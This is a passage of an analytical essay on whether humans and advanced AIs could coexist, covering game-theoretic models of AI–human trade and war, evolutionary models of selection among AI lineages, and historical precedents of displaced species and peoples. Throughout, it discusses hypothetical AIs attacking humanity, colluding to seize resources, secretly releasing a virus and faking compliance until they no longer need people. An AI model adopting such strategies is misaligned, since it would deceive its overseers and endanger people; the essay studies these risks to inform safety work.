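Cooperating for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Betrayal brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal if

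d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the weight must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A player's weight depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks another round is. A perfectly patient AI that saw a 40 percent chance of trade ending after each round, whatever the AI did, would have a weight of 0.6 and would still cooperate.

A stronger AI would lose less in a conflict and manage better without humans, so its P would be higher:

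| AI's payoff from conflict (P) | Weight it must give to the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 0.50 |
| 2.5 | At least 0.80 |
| 2.9 | At least 0.95 |
| Above 3 | No weight is enough |

Once P is above 3, the AI gets more from conflict than from peace, so patience no longer makes it cooperate. The condition also has to hold for each side separately. Humans might be willing to keep trading, but if they saw that the AI would soon prefer war, they would have a reason to attack first.

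The same formula shows a weakness in Salib and Goldstein's larger game. There, T is 5,000, R is 3 and P is 0 because the game ends after an attack, so the weight must be at least 4,997/5,000, or about 0.9994. With a weight of 0.99, even endless trade is worth only 3/0.01, or 300, far less than 5,000. More trades therefore can't always make up for discounting the future, although Salib and Goldstein say they generally would. A weight of 0.9994 would mean valuing a payoff a year from now at 80 percent of its value today if the two sides traded once a day, and at more than 99 percent if they traded once a month. Frequent or very profitable trade would therefore make peace much easier to sustain.

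The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep at least some of those earnings. A long history of profitable trade would then do little to protect people, because an AI's loss from attacking would be the trade still to come.

### Whether humans would remain worth trading with

Salib and Goldstein accept that peace fails if humans have nothing to offer. People could sell resources at first, but only until AIs had bought all they wanted. After that, people would have to trade their labour, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that it would pay enough to live on.

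In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible pays people to look after its servers, so that it can spend its own compute on mathematics. As in Noah Smith's argument about jobs, this trade makes sense only if the AI is short of chips. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

AIs might also find better trading partners. If robots or other AIs could supply most of what humans supplied, an AI would lose little by ending cooperation with humans, which raises P in the formula. The scarcity of chips partly offsets this, because a second AI would use compute and a human worker would not. Salib and Goldstein also suggest forbidding AIs to improve at certain tasks that humans do better. This could preserve demand for human work, but people would give up some of what AI could do for them. The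 rule would also have to bind every AI developer, because a single developer that ignored it could supply the replacements for human workers.

In later versions of the game, the outcome depends largely on whether AIs need people. In one, AIs help run supply chains and power grids but could manage without humans. A surprise attack gives the AIs a payoff of 4,000, compared with 3,500 for peace, so they still attack. In another, AIs rely on people to maintain and expand their data centres. An attack gives them 3,000 and peace gives them 4,000, so peace becomes possible if each side trusts the other enough.

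In a third version of the game, the AI faces a single AI company instead of humanity. A young AI that needs the company's hardware and staff gets 1,500 by attacking and 4,000 by cooperating. Once it can support itself elsewhere, it gets 5,000 by attacking, and cooperation breaks down. These payoffs are assumptions, but they illustrate how peace based on dependence may last only until robots can maintain data centres. That could be long enough to set up other safeguards, though the AI would have no reason to accept any that outlasted its need for people.

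### Rivalry among AIs and the enforcement of contracts

Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player. They argue that copies of the first AGI may share its goals and act together, and that its existence may discourage investment in others. If several AIs with different goals emerged, they might fight one another, which could kill human bystanders and would weaken the case for trade. A perfectly patient AI with a 30 percent chance of being destroyed by a rival in each round would give the next round a weight of only 0.7. With P at 2.5, the AI would no longer benefit from cooperating with humans.

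AIs that cooperated with one another could be just as dangerous. The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal, arguing that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to hide their goals. One commenter replies that an AI would look for ways around any rule that kept it from getting something it wanted. If the law let it own property but not release a virus, it might release one secretly when the expected profit outweighed the risk of getting caught.

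The commenter thinks human law works largely because almost everyone wants to follow the norms of their society. If 99 percent of people were sociopaths, nobody could rely on the police or the courts. Selfish AIs could agree to take what humans owned, or demand it in return for not attacking. The AIs' terms would get worse for humans as people had less to offer and became easier to defeat. Eventually, the AIs might offer humans only a painless death in return for not resisting.

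The post's author answers that AIs would also gain less from attacking humans as humans became less important. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals today. This is a good reply to the fear that AIs would kill people as rivals, but it is less reassuring if AIs want the land people live on. The author also suggests that AIs might protect weaker agents because they could one day be weaker than newer AIs themselves. That would give them a lasting reason to keep property secure, unless they could agree on rules that protected only AIs.

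Humans and AIs might fail to reach peace even if it were better for both. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that AIs' abilities are hard to measure and their workings hard to interpret, so each side could misjudge its chances of winning. A sudden increase in AI power could also make a bargain worthless, because the AIs could demand better terms or attack. Goldstein proposes measuring AIs' abilities better, limiting how fast they improve, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. The first two would help humans keep control, while the third would require them to give up some control in exchange for peace.

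### What humans would keep under a peaceful settlement

Legal rights could speed up marginalisation by letting AIs build up wealth. Salib and Goldstein mainly address a related danger, that AIs would use their earnings to become strong enough to win a war. They reply that without rights, moderately powerful AIs would attack almost immediately, so rights would at worst delay the war, though the delay might make it deadlier.

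Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights to reduce that danger. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could require them to report how they use compute. Courts could enforce these duties with fines, because AIs with property would have something to lose. The duties are also Salib and Goldstein's best answer to the fear of marginalisation. But AIs that mostly obeyed the law could still come to own most of the economy, and a government that relied on them for revenue might hesitate to fine them.

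The terms of a peaceful settlement would depend on each side's chance of winning a war and on how much the war would destroy. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects to get 40 percent by fighting, so each would accept any peaceful division that gave it more than that. Suppose instead that the AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning. They would expect 0.95 × 80, or 76 percent, from war and would accept no less in peace, so humans could get at most 24 percent. If the war also destroyed only 1 percent of resources, humans could get at most about 6 percent.

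Peace would still be better than war for both sides in all these cases, but humans would keep less as AIs became stronger. Humans could improve their position by making war more damaging. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. If such measures raised the share of resources destroyed in a war to 50 percent, AIs with a 95 percent chance of winning would expect to get only 47.5 percent of the original resources by fighting, so humans could hold out for as much as 52.5 percent.

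Humans might also have to share political power. In another version of the game, a state gives an AI more compute as it earns trust, along with perhaps 15 percent of the seats in the legislature, and keeps data centres dependent on human workers. This arrangement gives both sides their highest payoffs, although mutual attack remains a possible equilibrium. But an AI good at building coalitions could use its seats to weaken the rules meant to restrain it.

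Salib and Goldstein doubt that AIs would need the vote to feel secure. They note that foreign companies have reliable property rights in countries where they have no political rights, because those countries benefit from the trade. Humans could end up in a similar position in a world that AIs mostly owned and ran. If the argument works, people would keep their lives and property for as long as trading with them was worth more than attacking them, but the bargain would not give them control over the future. *Consider granting AIs freedom* predicts that even in less than ideal cases humans could secure something like a comfortable retirement, and treats that as good enough.

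## What evolutionary models say about humans and AIs surviving together

A settlement of that kind needs two sides that can weigh offers and keep promises. Evolutionary models instead treat humans and AIs as two populations that don't bargain, and describe how each grows or shrinks and which kinds of AI become common. Most measure humanity only by the number of people, so they are mainly relevant to survival.

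### Two species sharing one supply of resources

Ecologists describe competition between species with the Lotka–Volterra equations. Let H be the number of humans and A the number of AIs. Without AIs, the world could support Kₕ humans, and without humans it could support Kₐ AIs. The two populations then change at the rates

dH/dt = rₕH(1 − (H + aA)/Kₕ)

dA/dt = rₐA(1 − (A + bH)/Kₐ).

Here rₕ and rₐ are the rates at which each population grows when resources are plentiful. The number a compares how much room one AI takes from humans with how much one more person would take, and b is the equivalent effect of a person on AIs. For both populations to last, each must be able to recover from very low numbers while the other is at full strength. Humans can do so if aKₐ is less than Kₕ, so the conditions are

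a < Kₕ/Kₐ and b < Kₐ/Kₕ.

Suppose the world could support either 10 billion humans or 1,000 billion AIs. Humans would die out if each AI used or spoiled more than 1 percent of what a person needs, so a must be below 0.01 (10/1,000). The condition for AIs is very easy to meet, since each person would have to take the room of 100 AIs to drive them out. If each person takes the room of one AI (b = 1), about 9 billion people remain when a is 0.001, and about 1 billion when a is 0.009.

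The limit on a tightens as AIs become more numerous. If the world could support 100,000 billion AIs, a would have to be below 0.0001, and the value that had left room for 9 billion people would now leave room for none. The size of a depends on how far the two populations need the same things. It would be very small for AIs that ran on sunlight in deep space and large for AIs that built over farmland.

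Violence makes it even harder for both populations to survive. Affili (2021), in *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics*, studied a version of the model in which one population also attacks the other. Only one survives in the long run, and it is not always the attacker.

### Whether selection makes AIs selfish

The Lotka–Volterra model keeps *a* fixed, but each round of training can change how AIs treat people. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, expects this treatment to get worse. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers reuse old code and data in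 new models, and customers adopt some models more than others.

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to earn more. An AI that a company can easily switch off is less likely to last than one the whole business relies on. Even small advantages compound over time. If two variants start out equally common and one grows 1 percent faster per generation, it will be about 21,000 times as common as the other after 1,000 generations, and AI generations could be very short.

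This argument supports a loss of human control better than it supports extinction. Hendrycks compares humanity's future position to that of gorillas and tigers, whose survival now depends on people. Selfish AIs might still leave humans enough to live on if the two needed different resources.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that animal breeding also meets them. Just as breeders can select for docility, AI developers can choose systems that obey. Engineers also foresee some of the effects of their changes, redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from rivals, so AI development is very different from blind evolution in the wild. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger. The dispute is continuing, and in *What Does AI Want?*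 Boudry describes an exchange with three biologists and AI scholars who warn of "evolvable AI".

The comparison with breeding is fair as long as people choose which systems to copy. However, people can select only for what they notice, and Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by just appearing useful. The outcome therefore depends on how well humans judge AIs and how long AIs need human approval.

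### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao at MIT built a model around these two conditions. Its basic unit is an AI *instance*, a fixed amount of compute that runs one copy of an AI model. Instances that share an inherited pattern of behaviour form a *lineage*, such as a company's family of models. In each training cycle, a self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more instances. An instance counts as aligned, whatever its goals, if it spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to humans, such as public health or infrastructure maintenance.

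Helping is costly, so self-directed lineages would normally win. But instances that share software and hardware can all fail at once. After such a failure they need restoring, and humans may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. The model uses these quantities:

- **p** is the chance of a shared failure in any cycle.
- **s** is the accuracy of human judgement. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
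- **R** is how many successors human restoration gives an instance after a failure.
- **V** is how many successors an instance gets after a failure without human help.
- **m** is how many successors a self-directed instance has in a normal cycle.

| Behaviour | Average successors after a shared failure | Average successors in a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | sR + V | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)R + V | m |

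Growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a single disaster can cancel many good years. The lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. If a share f of its instances is aligned, that average is

p log[(1 − s)R + V + f(2s − 1)R] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures strike in 5 percent of cycles, helping costs 10 percent of earnings, humans judge perfectly and AIs cannot restore themselves. With m = 2 and R = 1, lineages that start at the same size fare as follows over 100 cycles, five of which bring failures:

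| Aligned share | Growth factor in a normal cycle | Growth factor after a failure | Final size, relative to the half-aligned lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. The half-aligned lineage gives up a little growth in normal cycles in exchange for protection against failures. No AI has to understand this trade-off or care about people, because lineages that happen to behave this way outgrow the rest.

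The best aligned share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(V/R)/(2s − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a result outside that range. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of failures and falls with the cost of helping. The next term is the protection that self-directed AIs get from human mistakes, and the last is the protection that AIs provide for themselves.

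An AI lineage that helps humans gains no advantage over its selfish rivals just by making humanity richer, because those rivals share the benefits. If humans restored AIs at random (s = 0.5), selection would favour AIs that gave no help at all, however much AIs as a whole depended on people.

### How accurate humans and how dependent AIs must be

Selection favours some help only if human accuracy is high enough and AIs' ability to restore themselves is low enough. When AIs cannot restore themselves, accuracy must be above

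((1 − p)c + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p).

When humans judge perfectly, the ratio V/R must be below

p / ((1 − p)c).

| If helping costs 10% of earnings | Failures in 5% of cycles | Failures in 2% of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Largest aligned share that restoration can sustain | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy needed for any alignment | Above 74% | Above 86% |
| Limit on AIs' own restoration, relative to humans' | 0.53 | 0.20 |

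If AIs fail in 2 percent of cycles, selection stops favouring AIs that help humans once AIs can do about a fifth of what humans do to restore them. AIs could therefore lose their reason to help long before they became fully independent. More reliable AIs would also weaken this protection, because they would need humans to restore them less often.

Rewards in normal cycles work better. If humans pay the instances they prefer a bonus worth a fraction B of normal earnings, selection favours complete alignment when (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is the accuracy and c is the cost. With 90 percent accuracy and a 10 percent cost, a bonus of 12.5 percent is enough, even if failures are rare.

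### How the protection could wear away

A lineage might invest in its own backups and repair systems. In the example with perfect judgement, giving up a tenth of earnings to help humans secures one successor after a failure. If putting the same tenth into repair systems secured more than one, the lineage would do best to stop helping altogether. The change is abrupt in the model because selection favours putting everything set aside for protection into whichever option secures more successors for the same amount.

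The number of AIs could also outgrow the supply of human help to restore them. Suppose failures occur in 5 percent of cycles, humans judge perfectly, and AIs' own repair capacity starts at 0.05 of humans'. The best aligned share is then 45 percent. If the number of AIs grows elevenfold while human repair crews stay the same size, each AI gets an eleventh as much human help. The ratio of AIs' own capacity to human help rises to 0.55, and selection favours no alignment. This applies to scarce help such as technicians' time, but a software patch can restore any number of copies.

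Finally, people may stop checking which AIs deserve help. Evaluation takes effort, but everyone benefits from the good behaviour it produces, so when evaluators get no extra benefit, people who avoid the work gradually replace them. In the 5 percent example, if AIs cannot restore themselves and some people restore them at random, about 49 percent of people must judge perfectly before selection favours any help. Governments solve similar problems by taxing everyone to pay for food inspectors, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions. Public evaluation is therefore a plausible remedy, as long as the public still controls the institutions that carry it out.

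Strict control can also favour AIs that fake compliance. Lo and Zhao consider penalties that reduce how fast an AI can spread if evaluators judge it self-directed. In their example, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent, faking help reduces it by 15 percent, and evaluators err 10 percent of the time. AIs that really comply grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Selfish AIs do better when the penalty is lower. When it is higher, fakers do better, because honest AIs are sometimes penalised by mistake while successful fakers never are.

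Alignment enforced by humans could also fade once human control ended. If people then restored AIs at random, helping lowered an AI's fitness by 5 percent, and AIs went through 50 generations for each human one, the ratio of fully aligned to selfish AIs would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value within one human generation. In three cases where people kept favouring helpful AIs, the population took a median of 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run mix. AIs might therefore seem safe for centuries while slowly becoming less safe.

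### Some alignment may not be enough

Selection can favour a little help for ever and still let humanity die out. Lo and Zhao represent human population growth as

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋],

where γ is growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity, and Λ is AI's influence, which rises with the number of AIs per person. If Λ can rise without limit, the aligned share that humans need is

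β₋ / (β₊ + β₋).

If aligned activity does twice as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm, humans need an aligned share of at least one third to survive. With failures in 2 percent of cycles, restoration alone sustains an aligned share of at most 20 percent. Humans would then die out however accurately they judged, provided that AIs could keep growing quickly without them. With failures in 5 percent of cycles, humans could survive, but the conditions would be stricter than those for having any alignment. If AIs' own restoration were negligible, human accuracy would have to be above 87 percent for humans to survive, compared with 74 percent for any alignment. If human accuracy were perfect, AIs' capacity for restoration would have to stay below 0.18 of humans', compared with 0.53.

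Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which AIs relied entirely on humans for restoration. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4 percent of them. Adding a reward worth 20 percent of normal earnings raised this to 36.4 percent. Nobody knows the real values, and Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. The large effect of rewards is more informative than either figure.

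### Why dependence can prevent extinction

In this model, AIs that cannot restore themselves (V = 0) cannot drive the human population to zero, even if they help too little. As people become fewer, they can restore fewer AIs after each failure. The number of AIs falls faster than the number of people, so the AIs do less harm and the human population starts to grow again. In one simulation, the aligned share stays at 20 percent, below the 32 percent humans need. The human population falls, the AIs collapse, people recover, and the AIs begin to multiply again. In the game-theoretic models, dependence gives AIs a reason to avoid conflict, but here it protects humans even if the AIs never consider it.

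Lo and Zhao prove only that human numbers do not shrink towards zero, and their equations allow fractions of a person. A real population that fell to a few scattered people might never recover. In their model, the harm also acts gradually, through birth and death rates, so the result does not cover an AI that released an engineered virus and killed everyone before the next failure.

Once AIs can restore themselves well enough to grow without people, whether humans survive can depend on luck. A larger human population can do more to restore AIs, which makes them more helpful. That lets the population grow further, but the process can also run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of failures from one starting point, and in 52 percent of them AIs became helpful enough to secure human survival within ten human generations. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation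 held back the AIs while the human population grew. An unsuccessful run had only one failure, and the AIs became too numerous too soon.

### A model that starts from mutual benefit

Chakraborty (2026) is more hopeful about stability in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. In this model, people gain from AI's abilities, while AIs rely on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. The simulations track human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. In them, wellbeing and AI development raise each other, and governance, which includes monitoring and the power to reverse decisions, keeps conflict down.

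Chakraborty ran the model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5 percent led to lasting mutual benefit, 40.5 percent to AI domination and 7 percent to little gain for either side. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to domination. As in Lo and Zhao's test, the percentages are shares of starting points rather than forecasts.

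In a separate comparison, moderate governance scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence that is close to 1 in the best case, while no governance scored 0.320 and excessive governance 0.352. The index counts AI development as a good in itself, so the low score for excessive governance partly reflects stunted AI, which people might gladly accept in return for safety. AI domination did not occur under excessive governance.

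Chakraborty's model comes closer than Lo and Zhao's to measuring what people would keep, because it includes governance as well as human wellbeing. However, it assumes that AIs will keep needing people. Lo and Zhao show how that need could disappear, and without it there would be little reason to expect the benefits to stay mutual.

### What the models assume about AIs and people

Selection requires behaviour to pass from one generation of AIs to the next. Developers reuse data, code and training methods, but they can also retrain a system to behave quite differently, which is not possible with inherited traits in animals. A sufficiently capable AI might also foresee the selection pressure and pretend to be helpful until it no longer needed people. Lo and Zhao include AIs that fake compliance, but not ones that plan to stop complying once they no longer need people.

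There must also be many competing lineages. If one AI took over, it would have no rivals to outgrow, and its own goals would decide what happened to people. Lo and Zhao's main results also assume that the copies within each lineage act independently, so that some help while others do not. But copies of the same model may well all act alike. A lineage could not then mix the two behaviours, and selection would favour either complete alignment or none. In the example with failures in 5 percent of cycles and perfect judgement, complete alignment would win only while AIs' own restoration capacity was below about 0.16 of humans'. That is close to the limit of 0.18 for human survival when copies act independently, so the assumption makes little difference to survival in this example.

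Lo and Zhao also reduce humanity to a population that grows when AIs help and shrinks when they do not. They do not model what people could decide for themselves, or how AI would affect births and deaths through food, income or war. In their best outcome, both populations grow without limit, but the number of AIs per person could also grow without limit. The human population could then grow in every generation while AIs came to control almost everything.

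## What happened to animals and peoples displaced by stronger rivals

Evolutionary models depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much an AI would take from people, but historical cases have actual outcomes. Horses lost their work to engines, Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans arrived, gorillas live in forests that people could clear, and colonised peoples lost most of their land. Writers on AI cite all of these as precedents, and their conclusions often depend on which one they choose.

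### Who chose the cases

The historian Matthew Lowenstein wrote about horses because advanced AI frightened him and he wanted to persuade people to take it seriously. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About*, which opposes a pause in AI development, compares people to the wolves that became dogs. Both comparisons may be good, but neither was chosen at random. Most familiar animals are also ones that survived, and nobody could ever cite a past human extinction.

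Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to reduce this bias by collecting many *reference classes*, groups of past events that resemble the one in question. How often an outcome occurred in a class, its *base rate*, then serves as a starting point for a forecast. The main estimates, for the first 50 years of superhuman AI, are these:

| Reference class | Chance of extinction: average (range) | Share of resources AI would control: average (range) |
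|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% (0–67%) | 6.0% (near 0–50%) |
| Other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0.005% (0–0.06%) | No estimate |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% (0.6–6.3%) | 13.7% (1.3–17.8%), as a chance of transforming society |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 20% (4.7–50%) |
| AI systems of the early 2020s | 0.07% (0–0.1%) | 30.5% (34.3–69.3%) |
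| Serious defects in products | 2.3% (near 0–58.5%) | No estimate |

Depending on how the classes are combined, the estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimated share of human resources that AGI would control ranges from 5 to 60 percent. These precedents therefore point more towards marginalisation than extinction, although people might still own the AIs that controlled those resources.

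The base rate of extinction depends heavily on which species are compared to superhuman AI. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If the arrival of superhuman AI resembles the arrival of humans, the base rate is 50 percent. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaged over all eight, the rate is about 6 percent, and averaged over 450 species of primate, it is about 0.1 percent.

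The estimate from earlier inventions has a similar weakness. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical assumption under which *n* threatening inventions without an extinction imply a risk of

0.5 / (n + 1)

from the next one. Someone who counts seven broad categories of invention gets about 6 percent, and someone who counts 81 separate inventions gets 0.6 percent. These are close to the two ends of the range in the table.

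Critics call this kind of argument *reference-class tennis*, because each side can answer the other's cases with its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which cases a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Freitas-Groff also calls the work rough, and it contains small errors. For example, the average given for AI's share of the economy, 30.5 percent, is lower than any of the estimates being averaged.

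### Horses

For most of the industrial revolution, new machines gave horses more work. Between 1830 and 1833, railway competition cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one. But passengers and goods still had to reach the stations. According to *learning more from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, so predictions of the end of the horse seemed wrong for decades.

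Engines eventually replaced horses for almost all work. Early tractors could not work among growing crops, but a model introduced in 1924 could. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reported that the number of horses and mules on US farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. Tractors worked faster, and in one study they cut the operating cost of some tasks by up to half.

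In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a massive upsurge in horse deaths and say that a similar fate for people would be the worst event in human history. Slaughter records suggest a less violent process, at least at first. In 1940, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 314,000, and the number slaughtered at federally inspected plants was only 6 percent of that decline. The proportion rose to 49 percent in 1956. The records leave out other slaughterhouses, but much of the decline probably came from farmers breeding too few animals to replace those that died. A human population could also shrink greatly through low birth rates, without any killing.

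Horse numbers have since partly recovered. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* put the US total at 6.65 million, about a quarter of the 1920 figure for horses and mules. Racing, competition and recreation each contribute almost six times as much to the economy as traditional horse work. The recovery favoured animals that people enjoyed. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) reports that registrations of Thoroughbred foals rose from about 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while donkeys and mules declined. But people's enjoyment of horses has not protected them consistently. Registrations across 11 breeds were 55 percent lower in 2022 than in 2001, partly because of the Great Recession.

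Lowenstein argues that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep giving up huge amounts of land to grow their feed. This is a serious objection to relying on affection to protect a group whose survival takes a lot of resources. It applies to people mainly in the early period, while they and AIs still need the same land.

Wild horses in the American West have survived without being useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Wild Horse and Burro Management* (2025) describes how a 1971 law protects them and wild donkeys (burros). In March 2025, about 73,000 of these animals lived on land run by the federal Bureau of Land Management, which had set a limit of about 25,600. The agency kept another 64,000 in corrals and pastures, and its programme cost $142 million that year. The law requires officials to destroy healthy surplus animals that nobody will adopt, but they have not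 done so since 1982, and Congress has usually barred funding for it. By March 2026, the number on the agency's land had risen to 85,466, according to its *Program Data*.

These herds are a clear case of marginalisation. Officials decide how many animals there should be, where they may live and which mares receive contraceptives. The spending ban also lasts only if Congress keeps renewing it, and the president's 2026 budget left it out.

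The Mercatus Center considers human "domestication" far more plausible than extinction. It argues that an AGI would need people to pay for its servers and repair its cables, and that trying to exterminate them would provoke sabotage and guerrilla war. But people had relied on domesticated horses for more than 5,000 years, and most horses disappeared within four decades once engines could do their work. An AGI could likewise stop needing people for repairs once machines could do them.

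### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for almost 400,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans arrived. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations into four groups: small populations that failed to replace themselves, environmental change (including new diseases), competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding. More than one may be right. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that claims of direct confrontation are unsubstantiated, so deliberate killing remains a guess.

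Amadei and colleagues show that absorption could have worked even if neither side had any advantage except numbers. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there. Suppose that newcomers supplied 1 percent of the parents in each 25-year generation. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, the Neanderthal share of the community's ancestry would be

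0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or about 2 percent. The researchers' own, more detailed model takes 10,000 to 30,000 years to replace almost all Neanderthal genes.

The genetic evidence fits this poorly, at least in northwestern Europe. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports DNA from 27 late Neanderthals. If modern humans had been joining Neanderthal communities, some late Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. Researchers have found no such ancestry in the 16 Neanderthals from less than 50,000 years ago whose nuclear DNA has been recovered. By contrast, all 13 sequenced modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry. One possible reason is that the children of mixed couples grew up mainly among modern humans. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found that harmful mutations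 had not built up over time, which is evidence against genetic decline as the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

Living people outside Africa have about 2 percent Neanderthal ancestry on average, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, but Neanderthals are still extinct. People and AIs cannot interbreed. If humans died out, AIs trained on human writing might preserve human languages and ideas as a similar legacy, though no humans would be alive to value it.

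### Great apes

Like Hendrycks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, compares humanity's possible future to the position of gorillas. He attributes human dominance to cleverer brains. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Intelligence may bring control only in combination with other abilities, such as building up technology over generations. This weakens the general rule that more intelligent species control less intelligent ones, but it is less reassuring about AI, because superhuman AIs would start with all the technology that humans had built up.

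People have harmed apes mostly by clearing forests, hunting and spreading disease. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Mountain gorillas have done better under protection. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, counts rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. Rangers guard the gorillas, vets treat them and tourists pay large sums to see them. The gorillas are still marginalised, because governments decide how much forest they keep.

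### Colonised peoples

The people Europeans colonised were as intelligent as the colonisers, but they lacked comparable weapons, large states to support them and resistance to European diseases. One group can therefore dominate another without being more intelligent.

Most estimates put the Indigenous population of what is now the United States in the millions before 1492. The census of 1900 counted about 237,000. Smallpox, measles and other diseases killed many people, as did war, massacre, hunger and forced removal. Tribal landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. In 2020, 9.7 million people described themselves as wholly or partly American Indian or Alaska Native, although some of the increase reflects changes in how people identify themselves.

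Treaties gave weak protection once land became valuable. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota and their allies in 1868. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. The treaty still gave later generations a legal claim, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land back.

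The Māori of New Zealand have recovered more. Their population fell to about 42,000 in 1896 and is now close to 900,000. Britain promised to respect their land in the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, but they later lost most of it. Since 1985, a tribunal has been able to investigate breaches of the treaty going back to 1840, and governments have paid compensation and returned some land.

Aboriginal Tasmanians came much closer to extinction. Several thousand lived in Tasmania when British colonists arrived in 1803. By 1847, after decades of killing, disease and exile, only 47 remained in the settlement where the government had confined them. Other families had also survived, though Europeans later declared Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct. In 2021, about 30,000 Tasmanians identified as Aboriginal.

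For most colonised peoples, then, the long-run outcome was marginalisation after mass death, followed by a partial recovery of rights.

### What protected the survivors

Usefulness, affection, law and the low value of the land they occupied could each explain why some survived:

| Case | Usefulness | Affection | Law | Low-value land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses | Protected them until tractors improved | Saved a minority | Little role | No, because feed needed farmland |
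| Wild horses | Almost none | Strong | Strong since 1971 | Some help, on western rangeland |
| Neanderthals | None known | Unknown | None | No clear evidence |
| Mountain gorillas | Some, through tourism | Strong | Strong, through national parks | Some help, on steep mountainsides |
| Native Americans | Limited, as in the fur trade | Weak at first | Often broken, later partly enforced | Helped until settlers wanted the land |

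Being useful to a stronger rival was the least reliable protection. It lasted only until a substitute arrived, and it did not ensure good treatment in the meantime. Spanish colonists on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola depended on the labour of the Taíno, but forced labour and disease destroyed most of the population within a few decades. The colonists then brought in enslaved Africans to do the work.

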